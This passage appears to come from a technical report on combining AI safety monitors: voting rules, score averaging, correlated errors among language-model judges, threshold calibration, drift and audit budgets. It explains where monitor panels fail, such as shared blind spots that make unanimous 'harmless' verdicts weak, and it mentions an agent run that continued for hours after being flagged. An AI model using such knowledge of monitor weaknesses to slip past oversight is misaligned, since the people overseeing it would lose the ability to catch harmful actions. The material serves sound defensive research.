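Condorcet's theorem uses one probability of being right, but a monitor has separate catch and false-alarm rates. Zhu (2018), in *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?*, analysed large panels with both rates. If the two classes are equally common, a majority vote beats a typical member only if the members' average catch rate is at least 50 per cent and their average false-alarm rate is at most 50 per cent. A monitor is useful if its catch rate is higher than its false-alarm rate, but a panel of useful monitors can still fail to meet this condition.

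This matters for monitors with strict thresholds, which often catch less than half of the harm. Suppose each monitor catches 40 per cent of harmful actions and falsely flags 5 per cent of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. A majority vote among three monitors catches 35 per cent of harmful actions, a vote among eleven catches 25 per cent, and a vote among 101 catches only about 2 per cent. False alarms also become rarer, but a large enough panel flags almost nothing. The company could fix this by requiring fewer flags or lowering each monitor's threshold.

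Zhu's main result requires the total correlation to stay limited as the panel grows. If every pair of voters has the same correlation λ, the variance of the number of flags is

n²λp(1 − p) + n(1 − λ)p(1 − p),

where p is the probability that one voter flags the action. The first term grows with the square of n, so the share of voters who flag never settles down to a fixed value. Zhu estimates that a large panel then behaves like 1/λ independent voters, which matches the limit for averages. Zhu calls the conclusions from this step speculative, because they use a normal approximation outside the conditions that justify it. At a correlation of 0.7, the estimate suggests that a majority vote can make more errors than a typical member even if the catch rate is above 50 per cent and the false-alarm rate below it. The largest possible improvement is a little over 4 percentage points.

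Correlations between flags aren't directly comparable with correlations between scores. If two monitors' normally distributed scores have a correlation of 0.5, their flags have a correlation of 0.33 when each monitor flags half of the actions, and only 0.20 when each flags 5 per cent. The flags look more independent because they discard information. So if two monitors' flags have a correlation of 0.2, averaging their scores may work less well than it would if the scores had a correlation of 0.2.

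### Do better models share more errors?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On a second set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, pairs agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

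Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to anyone, so differences between pairs of models are more informative. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models from the same company or with the same architecture. They also found more agreement between more accurate models, even after accounting for company and architecture. When a model acted as judge, it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. A monitor could likewise overlook a watched model's mistake if it would have made the same one.

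Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion about 130 models. Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right, so the researchers corrected for this. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time are both right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, which makes an expected overlap of 82 per cent. The basic measure is

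(observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap).

If these two models were both right or both wrong on 91 per cent of questions, the measure would be 0.5. They would both be wrong on 5.5 per cent of questions, more than five times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to use the probabilities that models assign to each answer and to treat different wrong answers as disagreement. They grouped models by accuracy and compared only models from different developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

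Later studies mostly confirm that errors overlap a lot, though fewer test whether the overlap grows with ability. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, these three forecasters count as about 1.2 independent ones. For human forecasters, the paper gives error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes nearly everyone wrong in the same direction.

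*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Their errors correlated at about 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme questions, so the 15 together were worth about 1.5 independent models. Pairs from the same family weren't distinguishably more correlated than other pairs. Mistakes in the answer key explained only a small part of the correlation.

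*Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, cites work by Gorecki and Hardt showing that models do differ and rarely all reject the same person. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.90 within one group of frontier models across 62 tasks, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, which had a correlation of 0.74 in the forecasting study. The studies used different tasks and possibly different versions of the models, so a company has to measure how correlated two models are on its own monitoring task.

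### Nine judges worth two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the effective number of independent votes in a panel of nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. An unlimited number of models with the same average correlation would be equivalent to about 2.6.

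All nine judges were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one pair. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent for independent judges. A unanimous verdict that an agent's action is harmless may therefore be much weaker evidence than it seems.

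Kohli repeated the test on two other sets of sentences and on a task of choosing the better of two answers. The table compares the majority vote with the best single judge and with a simulation of independent judges.

| Task | Majority vote | Best single judge | Independent judges (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of sentence pairs | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Second set of sentence pairs | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
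| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better answer | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The vote beat the best judge on only one task, by 0.2 percentage points. On the first set, Kohli removed each of the nine judges in turn, and accuracy rose in six cases. Mixing model families didn't help much either, because the three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the effective number of judges to 1.94.

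Some of these shared errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions, since human annotators often disagreed too. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80 per cent of annotators agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes. The comparison with the best judge is also slightly unfair to the panel, because a company can identify its best judge only if it has correct answers to test against.

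*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found the same problem among strong judges. In the study, 16 small models checked whether answers to maths, science and reasoning questions were right, making 64,824 judgements in each setting. The researchers then tested majority voting with every possible trio of the five best judges. The best trio was right 89.61 per cent of the time, and the best single judge 89.55 per cent. This difference is smaller than the statistical uncertainty, and the researchers picked the best trio after seeing its results. The trio also costs about three times as much to run.

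Neither study averaged suspicion scores, so neither shows whether averaging would have done better than voting. Kohli also tested weighted voting. Weighting each judge by its accuracy raised the result on the first set only from 72.0 to 72.2 per cent. Weights that also accounted for the correlations closed about a fifth of the gap to independent judges on one task, but did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

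### Why uncorrelated monitors can still be useless

Monitors' scores can have a low correlation because some of the monitors are bad, so choosing the monitors with the lowest correlation can make the average worse. Suppose a company has a strong monitor whose scores are, on average, two standard deviations higher on harmful actions than on harmless ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it catches 37 per cent of harmful actions. Averaging its scores with those of a monitor that guesses at random, whose errors are uncorrelated with its own, reduces this to 18 per cent. Averaging with an equally strong monitor raises it to 49 per cent, even if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

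Jha tested this on 24 monitors, all openly available models with 0.36 billion to 32 billion parameters. The monitors scored short programs, some containing a deliberate flaw. Jha measured skill much as Storf and colleagues did, but used only the part of the ROC curve with false-alarm rates up to 10 per cent, so random guessing scores 0.05. The monitors' skill ranged from 0.028 to 0.803.

For each of the 276 possible pairs, Jha measured how closely the two monitors' scores agreed on the flawed programs. This agreement had almost no relation to how much the pair's average improved on the better monitor alone (rank correlation +0.05), although people usually try to minimise it when building a diverse panel.

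To find out why, Jha modelled each score as

score = λ × detectability + error,

where detectability is how easy a flaw is to find in general, and λ is how closely the monitor's scores follow it. Two monitors can agree because they both follow detectability, which Jha calls shared signal, or because they have the same remaining errors. Jha estimated detectability from the average score of the other monitors. Pairs with more shared signal gained less from averaging (a rank correlation of −0.25), while pairs with more shared error gained more (+0.26). The ordinary measure of agreement adds the two, so they nearly cancel. The same pattern appeared in seven of eight evaluations.

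Pairs with more shared error gained more, which is surprising because the formula for the effective number implies the opposite. But that formula compares panels of equally skilled monitors, and skill varied greatly among Jha's pairs. Jha measured each gain against the better member of the pair, so differences in skill also affect the result. Jha doesn't claim that either kind of agreement caused the gains.

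More skilled monitors agreed much more with the rest of the pool (a rank correlation of 0.84) because of shared signal, while shared error hardly changed with skill. This seems to contradict Kim and Goel and their colleagues, who found that better models share more mistakes. Part of the explanation may be that Jha's model treats a flaw every monitor misses as hard to detect, so agreement about it counts as shared signal. Kim and Goel and their colleagues would count it as a shared mistake.

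Jha's best pair of monitors scored 0.808 and the best single monitor scored 0.803, but Jha found that pair by trying every combination on the test data. On new data, the best single monitor scored 0.733, trios chosen for skill scored 0.723, and panels of four scored 0.676. Trios chosen only for low agreement scored 0.068, barely better than guessing. Combining models with different origins had no measurable benefit. In an earlier pool of 22 monitors, models with a common origin seemed to agree significantly more, but the difference was no longer significant after Jha added two more monitors.

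All of these panels gave each member equal weight. The best possible weights could never do worse than the best single monitor, because they could ignore the others. For two monitors with normal scores, equal spread and an error correlation of r, the best weight for the weaker one is proportional to d₂ − r × d₁, where d₁ and d₂ are how far harmful actions raise the stronger and the weaker monitor's scores. If r is 0.5, the weaker monitor should get no weight when d₂ is half of d₁, and a negative weight when d₂ is smaller than that, because its scores are then most useful for estimating the shared error and subtracting it. Such weights depend on accurate estimates of both skill and correlation, which may be why the correlation-based weights in Kohli's study were unreliable.

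### Why Apollo Research and Jha disagree

Apollo Research found that averaging scores from different companies' models beat every individual model, whereas Jha found no panel that clearly beat the best individual monitor. The results probably differ mostly because the panels differed in how similar their members were in skill.

For two normal monitors with equal spread, a plain average beats the stronger one only if

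d₂ / d₁ > √(2(1 + r)) − 1.

For the average of two monitors' scores to beat the stronger monitor alone, the weaker one has to be at least 41 per cent as good as the stronger if their errors are independent, 73 per cent as good if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and about 90 per cent as good at 0.8. The two models in Apollo's best pair were close in ability, since each led on one of Apollo's two measures. In Jha's pool, two monitors scored about 0.8 and the next best scored less than 0.5, so adding almost any third monitor would weaken the panel.

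The tasks also differed. Apollo's monitors rated severity, and monitors doing that can make small errors in different directions, so averaging can cancel some of the errors. Jha's monitors looked for one hidden flaw in a short program. If most of a panel can't detect the flaw, averaging only dilutes the score of the monitor that can.

The two studies also measured success differently. Apollo's measures depend on how close ratings are to the reference at every level of severity, while Jha's depends only on how well scores separate flawed programs from honest ones at low false-alarm rates. If averaging moves a rating of 4 closer to the correct 5, Apollo's measures improve, but Jha's may not change.

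How much a panel appears to help depends on the baseline. In another of Jha's tests, six prompts for one model produced scores from 0.069 to 0.228. The best panel of prompts scored 0.226, which is 52 per cent better than the standard prompt's 0.149 but no better than the best single prompt. A company that would otherwise use the standard prompt therefore gains a lot from the panel, but one with enough examples to find the best prompt can get about the same score with a single monitor.

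Apollo's and Jha's results are more similar than their conclusions. Apollo's best panels improved the rank correlation by only 0.01 to 0.02 on the data used to choose them, and Jha's best pair also had only a small lead on the data used to choose it. Jha's panels lost that lead on new data, so Apollo's advantage might shrink on new data too.

### Giving monitors different evidence

A company can measure shared false alarms fairly easily because it has plenty of harmless actions, but shared misses are harder to measure. Kohli's estimate of the effective number became stable at about 200 items. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a company would need about two million actions to collect 200 harmful ones, and it would have to recognise them without relying on the monitors it was testing. Artificial examples are the practical alternative, but monitors may share more or fewer misses on these than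 on real harmful actions.

Giving monitors different evidence may reduce the overlap in their errors more than running them on different models. In Dietrich and List's model, an additional juror can correct for misleading evidence only by having separate evidence. The fingerprint and face programs in the NIST study worked well together for this reason. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that, at equal safety, requiring agreement across independent evidence sources blocked 0.9 per cent of correct payments, while the best vote count blocked 7.4 per cent. For a coding agent, one monitor could read the transcript, another the changes to files and a third the network traffic, so that a misleading transcript would affect only one of the three scores.

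## Where should the thresholds go?

An averaging rule has one threshold to set. A k-of-n rule has a threshold for each monitor and a value of k, so a company with three monitors has to choose four numbers. Many combinations of the four give the same overall false-alarm rate.

The simplest approach is to choose k, the number of flags needed to raise an alarm, give every monitor the same local false-alarm rate p, and find the p at which the whole rule meets its target false-alarm rate. In the earlier worked example, with three independent monitors and a target of 1 per cent, p was 0.33 per cent under the any-flag rule, 5.9 per cent under the majority rule and 21.5 per cent if all three had to flag.

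If the monitors always agree, every rule triggers exactly when a single monitor would, so p has to be 1 per cent for all three. The next table adds a case in between, with normally distributed scores as before.

| Rule | Independent | Error correlation 0.5 | Always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-flag | 0.33% | 0.36% | 1% |
| Majority | 5.9% | 2.4% | 1% |
| All three must flag | 21.5% | 7.6% | 1% |

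A correlation of 0.5 between monitors hardly changes the right setting for the any-flag rule, because the thresholds are so high that even correlated monitors rarely flag the same harmless action. The same correlation more than halves the right setting for the majority rule.

As with averaging, a company can avoid estimating the correlation by fitting p to harmless actions that all the monitors have scored. For a given k, p is the only number to fit. Unequal local rates may catch more harm when the monitors differ in skill, but only tests on harmful actions can show which combination of rates is best. If the company has few harmful examples, its choice would mostly reflect chance.

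### How false alarms add up

Suppose a company skips this step and leaves each monitor at a threshold chosen for use on its own. With ten independent monitors, each with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the any-flag rule raises false alarms on 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent, of harmless actions. That is about 96,000 false alarms per million harmless actions, compared with 10,000 for a single monitor.

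*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) gives two standard corrections for detectors that run in parallel. The Šidák correction assumes the detectors are independent and sets each one's false-alarm rate to 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n), where α is the overall target and n is the number of detectors. The Bonferroni correction sets each rate to α/n, as the guaranteed any-flag cut-off described earlier does. For ten monitors and an overall target of 1 per cent, the corrections give almost the same rate for each monitor, 0.1005 and 0.1 per cent. If the monitors always agree, both corrections leave the overall rate at about 0.1 per cent, a tenth of what the company intended.

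Real monitors share some false alarms, so their combined false-alarm rate is lower than the sum of their individual rates. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors that screen requests to a language model, in all 21 possible pairs. At its threshold, each monitor flagged 1 per cent of 10,000 harmless requests. With those thresholds unchanged, the any-flag rule had a false-alarm rate of 1.5 to 1.9 per cent, depending on the pair.

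The best pair of monitors missed 108 of 344 harmful requests that the model had answered, while the best single monitor missed 153. Most of the difference came from the pair's higher false-alarm rate of 1.8 per cent. At that rate, the best single monitor missed 116. When Karne tightened both thresholds to bring each pair down to 1 per cent, the best pair missed 163, and no pair did better than the best monitor alone.

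Karne also tried averaging, after replacing each score with its rank among the harmless requests. At the same false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, averaging missed fewer harmful requests than the any-flag rule in 13 of the 21 pairs. Six of the eight exceptions included Llama Guard 3, the weakest monitor, which missed 321 of the 344 requests on its own. Only one average beat the best single monitor, with 133 misses. This is a fair comparison of the two rules, but the pairs share members, so they aren't 21 independent tests. The monitors also read requests from users, not the actions of an agent.

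### Adding a weak monitor to a strong one

Daugman explains in *Combining Multiple Biometrics* how adding a second test to a good one can make the results worse. The example has two independent identity checks. Failing a check corresponds to a flag, so rejecting a genuine person is a false alarm and accepting an impostor is a miss. The false-alarm and miss rates are both 1 per cent for the weak check and both 0.1 per cent for the strong one. The table gives the expected errors for 100,000 genuine people and 100,000 impostors.

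| Rule | False alarms | Misses | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak check alone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Strong check alone | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Any-flag | 1,099 | 1 | 1,100 |
| Both must flag | 1 | 1,099 | 1,100 |

With the thresholds unchanged, either combination makes 5.5 times as many errors as the strong check alone. The any-flag rule adds nearly all of the weak check's false alarms but avoids 99 misses.

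Making the weak check's threshold stricter fixes this. Suppose both checks have normally distributed scores, and the weak one now falsely flags only 0.01 per cent of genuine people. It then catches about 82 per cent of impostors. The any-flag rule produces about 110 false alarms and 18 misses, or 128 errors in total, so the weak check now helps.

For the any-flag rule, Daugman requires the weak check's false-alarm rate to be below twice the strong check's error rate, a limit of 0.2 per cent here. That limit is too loose if the strong check's threshold stays where it is. With a false-alarm rate of 0.15 per cent for the weak check, the pair would still make about 254 errors. The weak check reduces the total only if its false-alarm rate is below the strong check's miss rate multiplied by the weak check's catch rate, which is roughly 0.1 per cent here.

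Daugman's totals also depend on having as many impostors as genuine people. Suppose instead that only 20 of 200,000 actions are harmful. The strong monitor alone raises about 200 false alarms, and the any-flag rule about 2,200. Requiring both flags cuts the false alarms to about 2 and still catches 98.9 per cent of harmful actions. Requiring both looked as bad as any-flag in the table, but here it is clearly better than the strong monitor alone, unless a missed harmful action would be extremely damaging.

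A mailing-list reply, *Read two biometrics, get worse results* (dan at geer.org, 2005), describes how medical screening avoids Daugman's problem. Doctors first use a cheap test that misses almost nobody, then give the people it flags a more expensive test with few false positives. Both tests must flag a patient, and the first has a low threshold. A company that arranges its monitors this way also saves money, because the expensive monitor reads only the actions that the cheap one flagged.

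### How costs and the base rate set the threshold

If a company can put a price on its mistakes, it can calculate the best threshold directly. Let π be the base rate. Acting on an alarm is worthwhile if the action's likelihood ratio is at least

(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − π) / π.

The second factor is the odds that an action is harmless, estimated before any monitor reads it. The threshold should be higher when harmful actions are rarer and lower when the harm would be more severe. The next table applies the formula to the average of the three normal monitors, assuming one action in 10,000 is harmful.

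| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Likelihood ratio needed | Pooled threshold | False-alarm rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 2.04 | 0.02% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.27 | 1.4% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.50 | 19% | 81% |

A company that can't say how bad a miss is can choose a false-alarm rate and work out how many false alarms that choice treats as equal to one miss. With these monitors, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 12.5 at the threshold. Choosing that rate therefore treats one missed harmful action as about as bad as 800 false alarms. If harm is ten times rarer than the company thinks, the same threshold treats a miss as about as bad as 8,000 false alarms.

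The base rate is often the least certain of these numbers. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* presents the Neyman–Pearson criterion, which fixes the false-alarm rate, as the approach to use when prior probabilities are unknown. The number of alarms people can audit may also determine that rate.

### Choosing k from 174,384 votes

With votes, a company can adjust k, the number of flags required, as well as the local thresholds. The worse a miss is compared with a false alarm, the smaller k should be. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) measured how much this helps.

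In one study, 28 language models approved or rejected 1,557 items in four screening tasks. The models checked whether evidence supported a claim, whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, whether a program worked, and whether an answer was true or a common misconception. Each model judged every item four times, once at temperature 0 and three times with some randomness, for a total of 174,384 votes.

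Li and Hai count approvals, so a rejection in their rules corresponds to a flag. If an item needs approval from every member, a single rejection stops it, which is the any-flag rule. If one approval is enough, all the members must flag the item to stop it. In general, if an item needs k approvals from n members, n − k + 1 flags stop it.

Their model of shared errors gives each member a hidden score,

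zᵢ = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × εᵢ,

where W is a common factor that affects every member, εᵢ is the member's own noise, and ρ is the correlation between members' errors. W and each εᵢ follow a standard normal distribution. Suppose each member is right 80 per cent of the time, so it makes a mistake when its score is more than 0.84 standard deviations in the wrong direction. In a very large panel the individual noise cancels, and the majority is wrong whenever √ρ × W alone exceeds 0.84. For members who are right with probability a, the majority's error rate therefore approaches

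Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a) / √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

Li and Hai estimated an average ρ of about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families. At that correlation, a majority vote is still wrong 14 per cent of the time, however many members vote, compared with 20 per cent for one member. Over the middle 90 per cent of the correlations they measured, from 0.24 to 0.85, the majority's error rate runs from 4 to 18 per cent. Changing k trades misses against false alarms, but no rule that uses only the votes can eliminate the errors.

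To compare rules, Li and Hai calculated a loss equal to the false-alarm rate plus κ times the miss rate, where κ is the odds that an item is bad multiplied by the harm of a miss relative to that of a false alarm. They used five values of κ from 0.25 to 4 and panels of three to nine members. They estimated each member's error rates and the correlations on the odd-numbered items, chose k, and measured the loss on the even-numbered ones.

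| How the panel chose k | Average loss (× 100) |
|---|---|
| Always a majority | 60.25 |
| From costs, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| From costs, with dependence modelled | 50.77 |

For comparison, a company that ignored the votes and always flagged everything or always flagged nothing, whichever led to a smaller loss, would have an average loss of 75. Choosing k from the costs provided 82 per cent of the total improvement over the majority rule. Modelling the dependence added another 1.73 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.68 to 2.33. The two cost-based methods chose different values of k in 41 per cent of cases, so many of those choices must have had similar losses. A company with time for only one of these steps should choose k from the costs.

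In this model, an action that nobody flags can also be more suspicious than one that a single member flags. This can happen if members' misses are more strongly correlated than their false alarms, because the common factor may have caused every member to miss the harm. No k-of-n rule can use this pattern, because each one treats more flags as more evidence of harm.

These panels returned only votes, so the study can't show whether averaging would have done better. The relative harm of misses and false alarms in the study also differs from that in agent monitoring. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, κ reaches 0.25 only if a miss is at least 2,500 times as bad as a false alarm. If κ is lower, the best rule may require more flags than the rules Li and Hai found.

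### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

A company usually sets its threshold by ranking the scores of known harmless actions. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compared several statistical monitoring methods and found that calibrating a single threshold was simple and effective, although the result can be no better than the underlying score.

How precisely a threshold can be set depends on how many harmless examples score above it. With 1,000 harmless examples, about 10 score above a 1 per cent threshold and only one scores above a 0.1 per cent threshold. A chance count of 10 has a standard deviation of about 3, so a threshold that seems to flag 1 per cent of harmless examples could easily flag 0.7 or 1.3 per cent. The position of the 0.1 per cent threshold depends on a single unusual example.

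Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, showed that setting the threshold so that the sample's false-alarm rate matches the target isn't safe. The true rate exceeded the target in about half of their 1,000 simulated data sets. They instead raise the threshold until the true rate has only a small chance, such as 5 per cent, of exceeding the target.

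The strictest threshold this method can choose is the highest of the n harmless scores. The true false-alarm rate exceeds α at that threshold only if none of the n examples fall in the top share α of the distribution, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Reducing this probability to 5 per cent takes at least log 0.05 / log(1 − α) examples, which is 299 for a target false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent.

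These numbers are minimums, and a company with only that many examples will miss more harmful actions. With 1,000 examples and a target of 1 per cent, the method allows only 4 examples above the threshold instead of 10. The average of the three normal monitors then catches about 20 per cent of harmful actions instead of 28 per cent. With 10,000 examples, the method allows 83 above the threshold, and the average catches about 25 per cent.

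Cruder guarantees need far more data. Under a bound in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), the true rate can exceed the target by at most √(log(2/δ) / (2m)), where m is the number of harmless examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For 1,000 examples and a 5 per cent chance of failure, this is 4.3 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful for a target of 1 per cent.

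All these calculations assume independent examples. A thousand actions from 20 coding sessions contain much less information than a thousand from separate sessions, because actions in one session resemble each other. The company should also test the threshold on harmless actions it didn't use when setting the threshold, as *Information-Geometric Detection via Local SPD Structure Fields in the Time–Frequency Domain* does for a signal detector.

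### When the actions change

More examples don't help if they come from the wrong source. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate on curated harmless prompts. On prompts from real users, one detector's false-alarm rate was between 11.6 and 27.2 per cent, depending on the language model whose internal state it read. Thresholds set on equally small samples of real users' prompts gave lower rates, so the problem was the source of the examples. Even two collections of real conversations can differ. In Karne's study, thresholds that flagged 1 per cent of one collection flagged 2.0 to 3.6 per cent of another.

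A monitor's scoring can also shift when its prompt changes. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026), adding a record of earlier checks and repairs to the prompt made three language models less likely to report errors in all 15 combinations of model and wording. The models did not get detectably better at telling correct work from incorrect work. A company that adds background information to a monitor's prompt should therefore set the monitor's threshold again.

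The damage from such a shift depends on the combining rule. Suppose the company has set each rule to a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, and one of the three normal monitors then starts giving every action a score one standard deviation higher. The false-alarm rate would rise to 3.5 per cent under the majority rule, 4.0 per cent under averaging and 5.0 per cent under any-flag.

A company can notice drift without labels by comparing recent scores with a stored reference set. Leong tested a detector that does this with the latest 100 scores. It detected 87 per cent of the changes, on average about 40 inputs after they began. However, these were large artificial changes, mostly from harmless prompts to harmful ones. On more varied harmless traffic, the detector's false alarms rose 5.4 times, so it needs a representative sample too.

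When scores change, somebody has to check a sample of actions to find out whether the monitors have become less accurate or the agent has become more dangerous. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reduces this work by combining a few human labels with many from a model, while keeping the rate of false drift alarms below a chosen limit.

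### When a monitor joins or leaves the panel

Adding a monitor changes the false-alarm rate of the whole rule, even if the existing monitors stay the same. The next table shows the effect of adding a fourth equally good, independent monitor to the three normal ones. A majority of four means three flags.

| Rule | False alarms, old thresholds | Catch rate, old thresholds | Catch rate, re-fitted to 1% |
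|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.36% | 25% | 37% |
| Majority | 0.08% | 7% | 27% |
| Any-flag | 1.33% | 16% | 13% |

With three monitors, the majority rule catches 20 per cent of harmful actions. If the company adds a good fourth monitor and leaves the thresholds alone, the rule catches only 7 per cent. To benefit from the new monitor, the company has to lower each local threshold under the majority rule and raise it under the any-flag rule. With averaging, it has to lower the pooled threshold, because the average of four scores varies less than the average of three.

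Replacing a monitor also requires new settings. The company has to measure the new monitor's usual scores before standardising or ranking them, and estimate its weight if the average is weighted. Even retraining the same model can change its scores enough to require a new threshold. After one of Karne's retraining runs, a monitor gave 7 to 11 per cent of ordinary prompts a score near 1, and its threshold had to rise to 0.9995 to keep false alarms at 1 per cent.

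Local thresholds are easier to update when the company replaces a monitor. It can set the new monitor's threshold from that monitor's own scores and leave the others unchanged, whereas a pooled threshold requires scores from every monitor on the same actions. Resetting the local threshold keeps the local false-alarm rate constant, but the overall rate may still change because the new monitor may share more or fewer false alarms with the others than the old one did.

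A monitor's own error rate is also a poor guide to how much it adds to a panel. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) tested fixed rules and language-model judges on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. Extra rules reduced the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent, but caught nothing that the existing rules and three judges together hadn't already caught. A blocklist of 50 patterns missed 85.7 per cent of the actions on its own, yet added nine catches under the study's strict scoring. A company should therefore retest the whole panel, not just the new monitor, after every change and set the thresholds from those results.

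## How does a limited audit budget change the choice?

A company that can audit only a fixed number of actions can rank a finished batch by suspicion and audit from the top until the budget runs out, so it doesn't need to estimate a pooled threshold in advance. With 200 audits, the score of the 200th action becomes the threshold. If a monitor starts adding a point to every score in the batch, the ranking by average score stays the same. This method works only for auditing finished actions, not for blocking actions before they happen.

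Real audit budgets can be very small. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. AI models filter and summarise these, and people then read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. A flag alone is therefore little help in choosing which transcripts to read.

With a fixed budget, only the top of the ranking matters. Swapping the actions ranked 50,000th and 60,000th changes nothing, because nobody will audit either. *Ranking the best instances* divides the problem into finding the best items and ordering them. A company that audits all of its top 200 actions only needs to find them, unless delay is harmful. In one incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began the review three minutes later, but the run continued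 for another two and a half hours. When delay matters, auditors should start with the most suspicious actions.

### Measuring the top of a ranking

The rest of this section uses an example with 100,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and a budget of 200 audits. We assume for now that an auditor always recognises harm. Three independent monitors score every action, and their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each monitor catches 40 per cent of harmful actions at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, so harmful actions score 2.07 points higher on average than harmless ones.

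Precision among audited actions is the number of harmful actions audited divided by the number of audits. *Surrogate Functions for Maximizing Precision at the Top* (2015) calls this measure precision@k, where k is the number of items picked. Here it can't exceed 10 per cent, because there are 200 audits and only 20 harmful actions. For a given batch and budget, the rule with the highest precision also has the highest catch rate, since both rise with the number of harmful actions audited.

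The full area under the ROC curve can be misleading when the audit budget is limited. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Each monitor in the example has a high area, 0.93, but auditing one monitor's top 200 actions finds only about 4 of the 20 harmful ones. This happens because, as *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) explains, the full area includes many thresholds the company will never use.

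The partial area under the curve covers only a chosen range of false-alarm rates. *Large-scale Optimization of Partial AUC in a Range of False Positive Rates* (Yao, Lin and Yang, 2022) also uses this definition. If the range runs from 0 to f, dividing the area by f gives the average catch rate over that range. This is useful when the budget varies from week to week, but f has to match the budget. In the example, 200 audits allow a false-alarm rate of at most 0.2 per cent. Storf and colleagues' limit of 20 per cent would allow about 20,000 false alarms in this batch.

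*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports the catch rate at a single limit, a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. This is closer to what an auditor needs, though it would still produce about 10,000 false alarms here. Some of the paper's monitors couldn't meet even that limit on one of the benchmark's two kinds of misuse. One flagged 63 per cent of harmless sessions at its strictest threshold, because so many of those sessions contained a message with the highest score, and a threshold can't separate actions that have the same score.

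### Why vote counts tie

Counting flags from n monitors sorts actions into only n + 1 levels, from no flags to n flags. Three monitors give four levels and ten monitors give eleven, however many actions there are. If each monitor in the example keeps the threshold that gives it a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the expected numbers are:

| Flags | Harmless actions | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
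| 2 | 30 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 2,940 | 8.6 |
| 0 | 97,010 | 4.3 |

The company first audits every action with two or three flags. That takes about 37 audits and finds 7 harmful actions, or nearly one for every five audits. It then has 163 audits left for about 2,950 actions with exactly one flag. These all have the same count, so the company has to choose among them at random. Only one in 340 is harmful, so the 163 audits find about 0.5 harmful actions on average. In total, the company can expect to find 7 or 8 of the 20 harmful actions.

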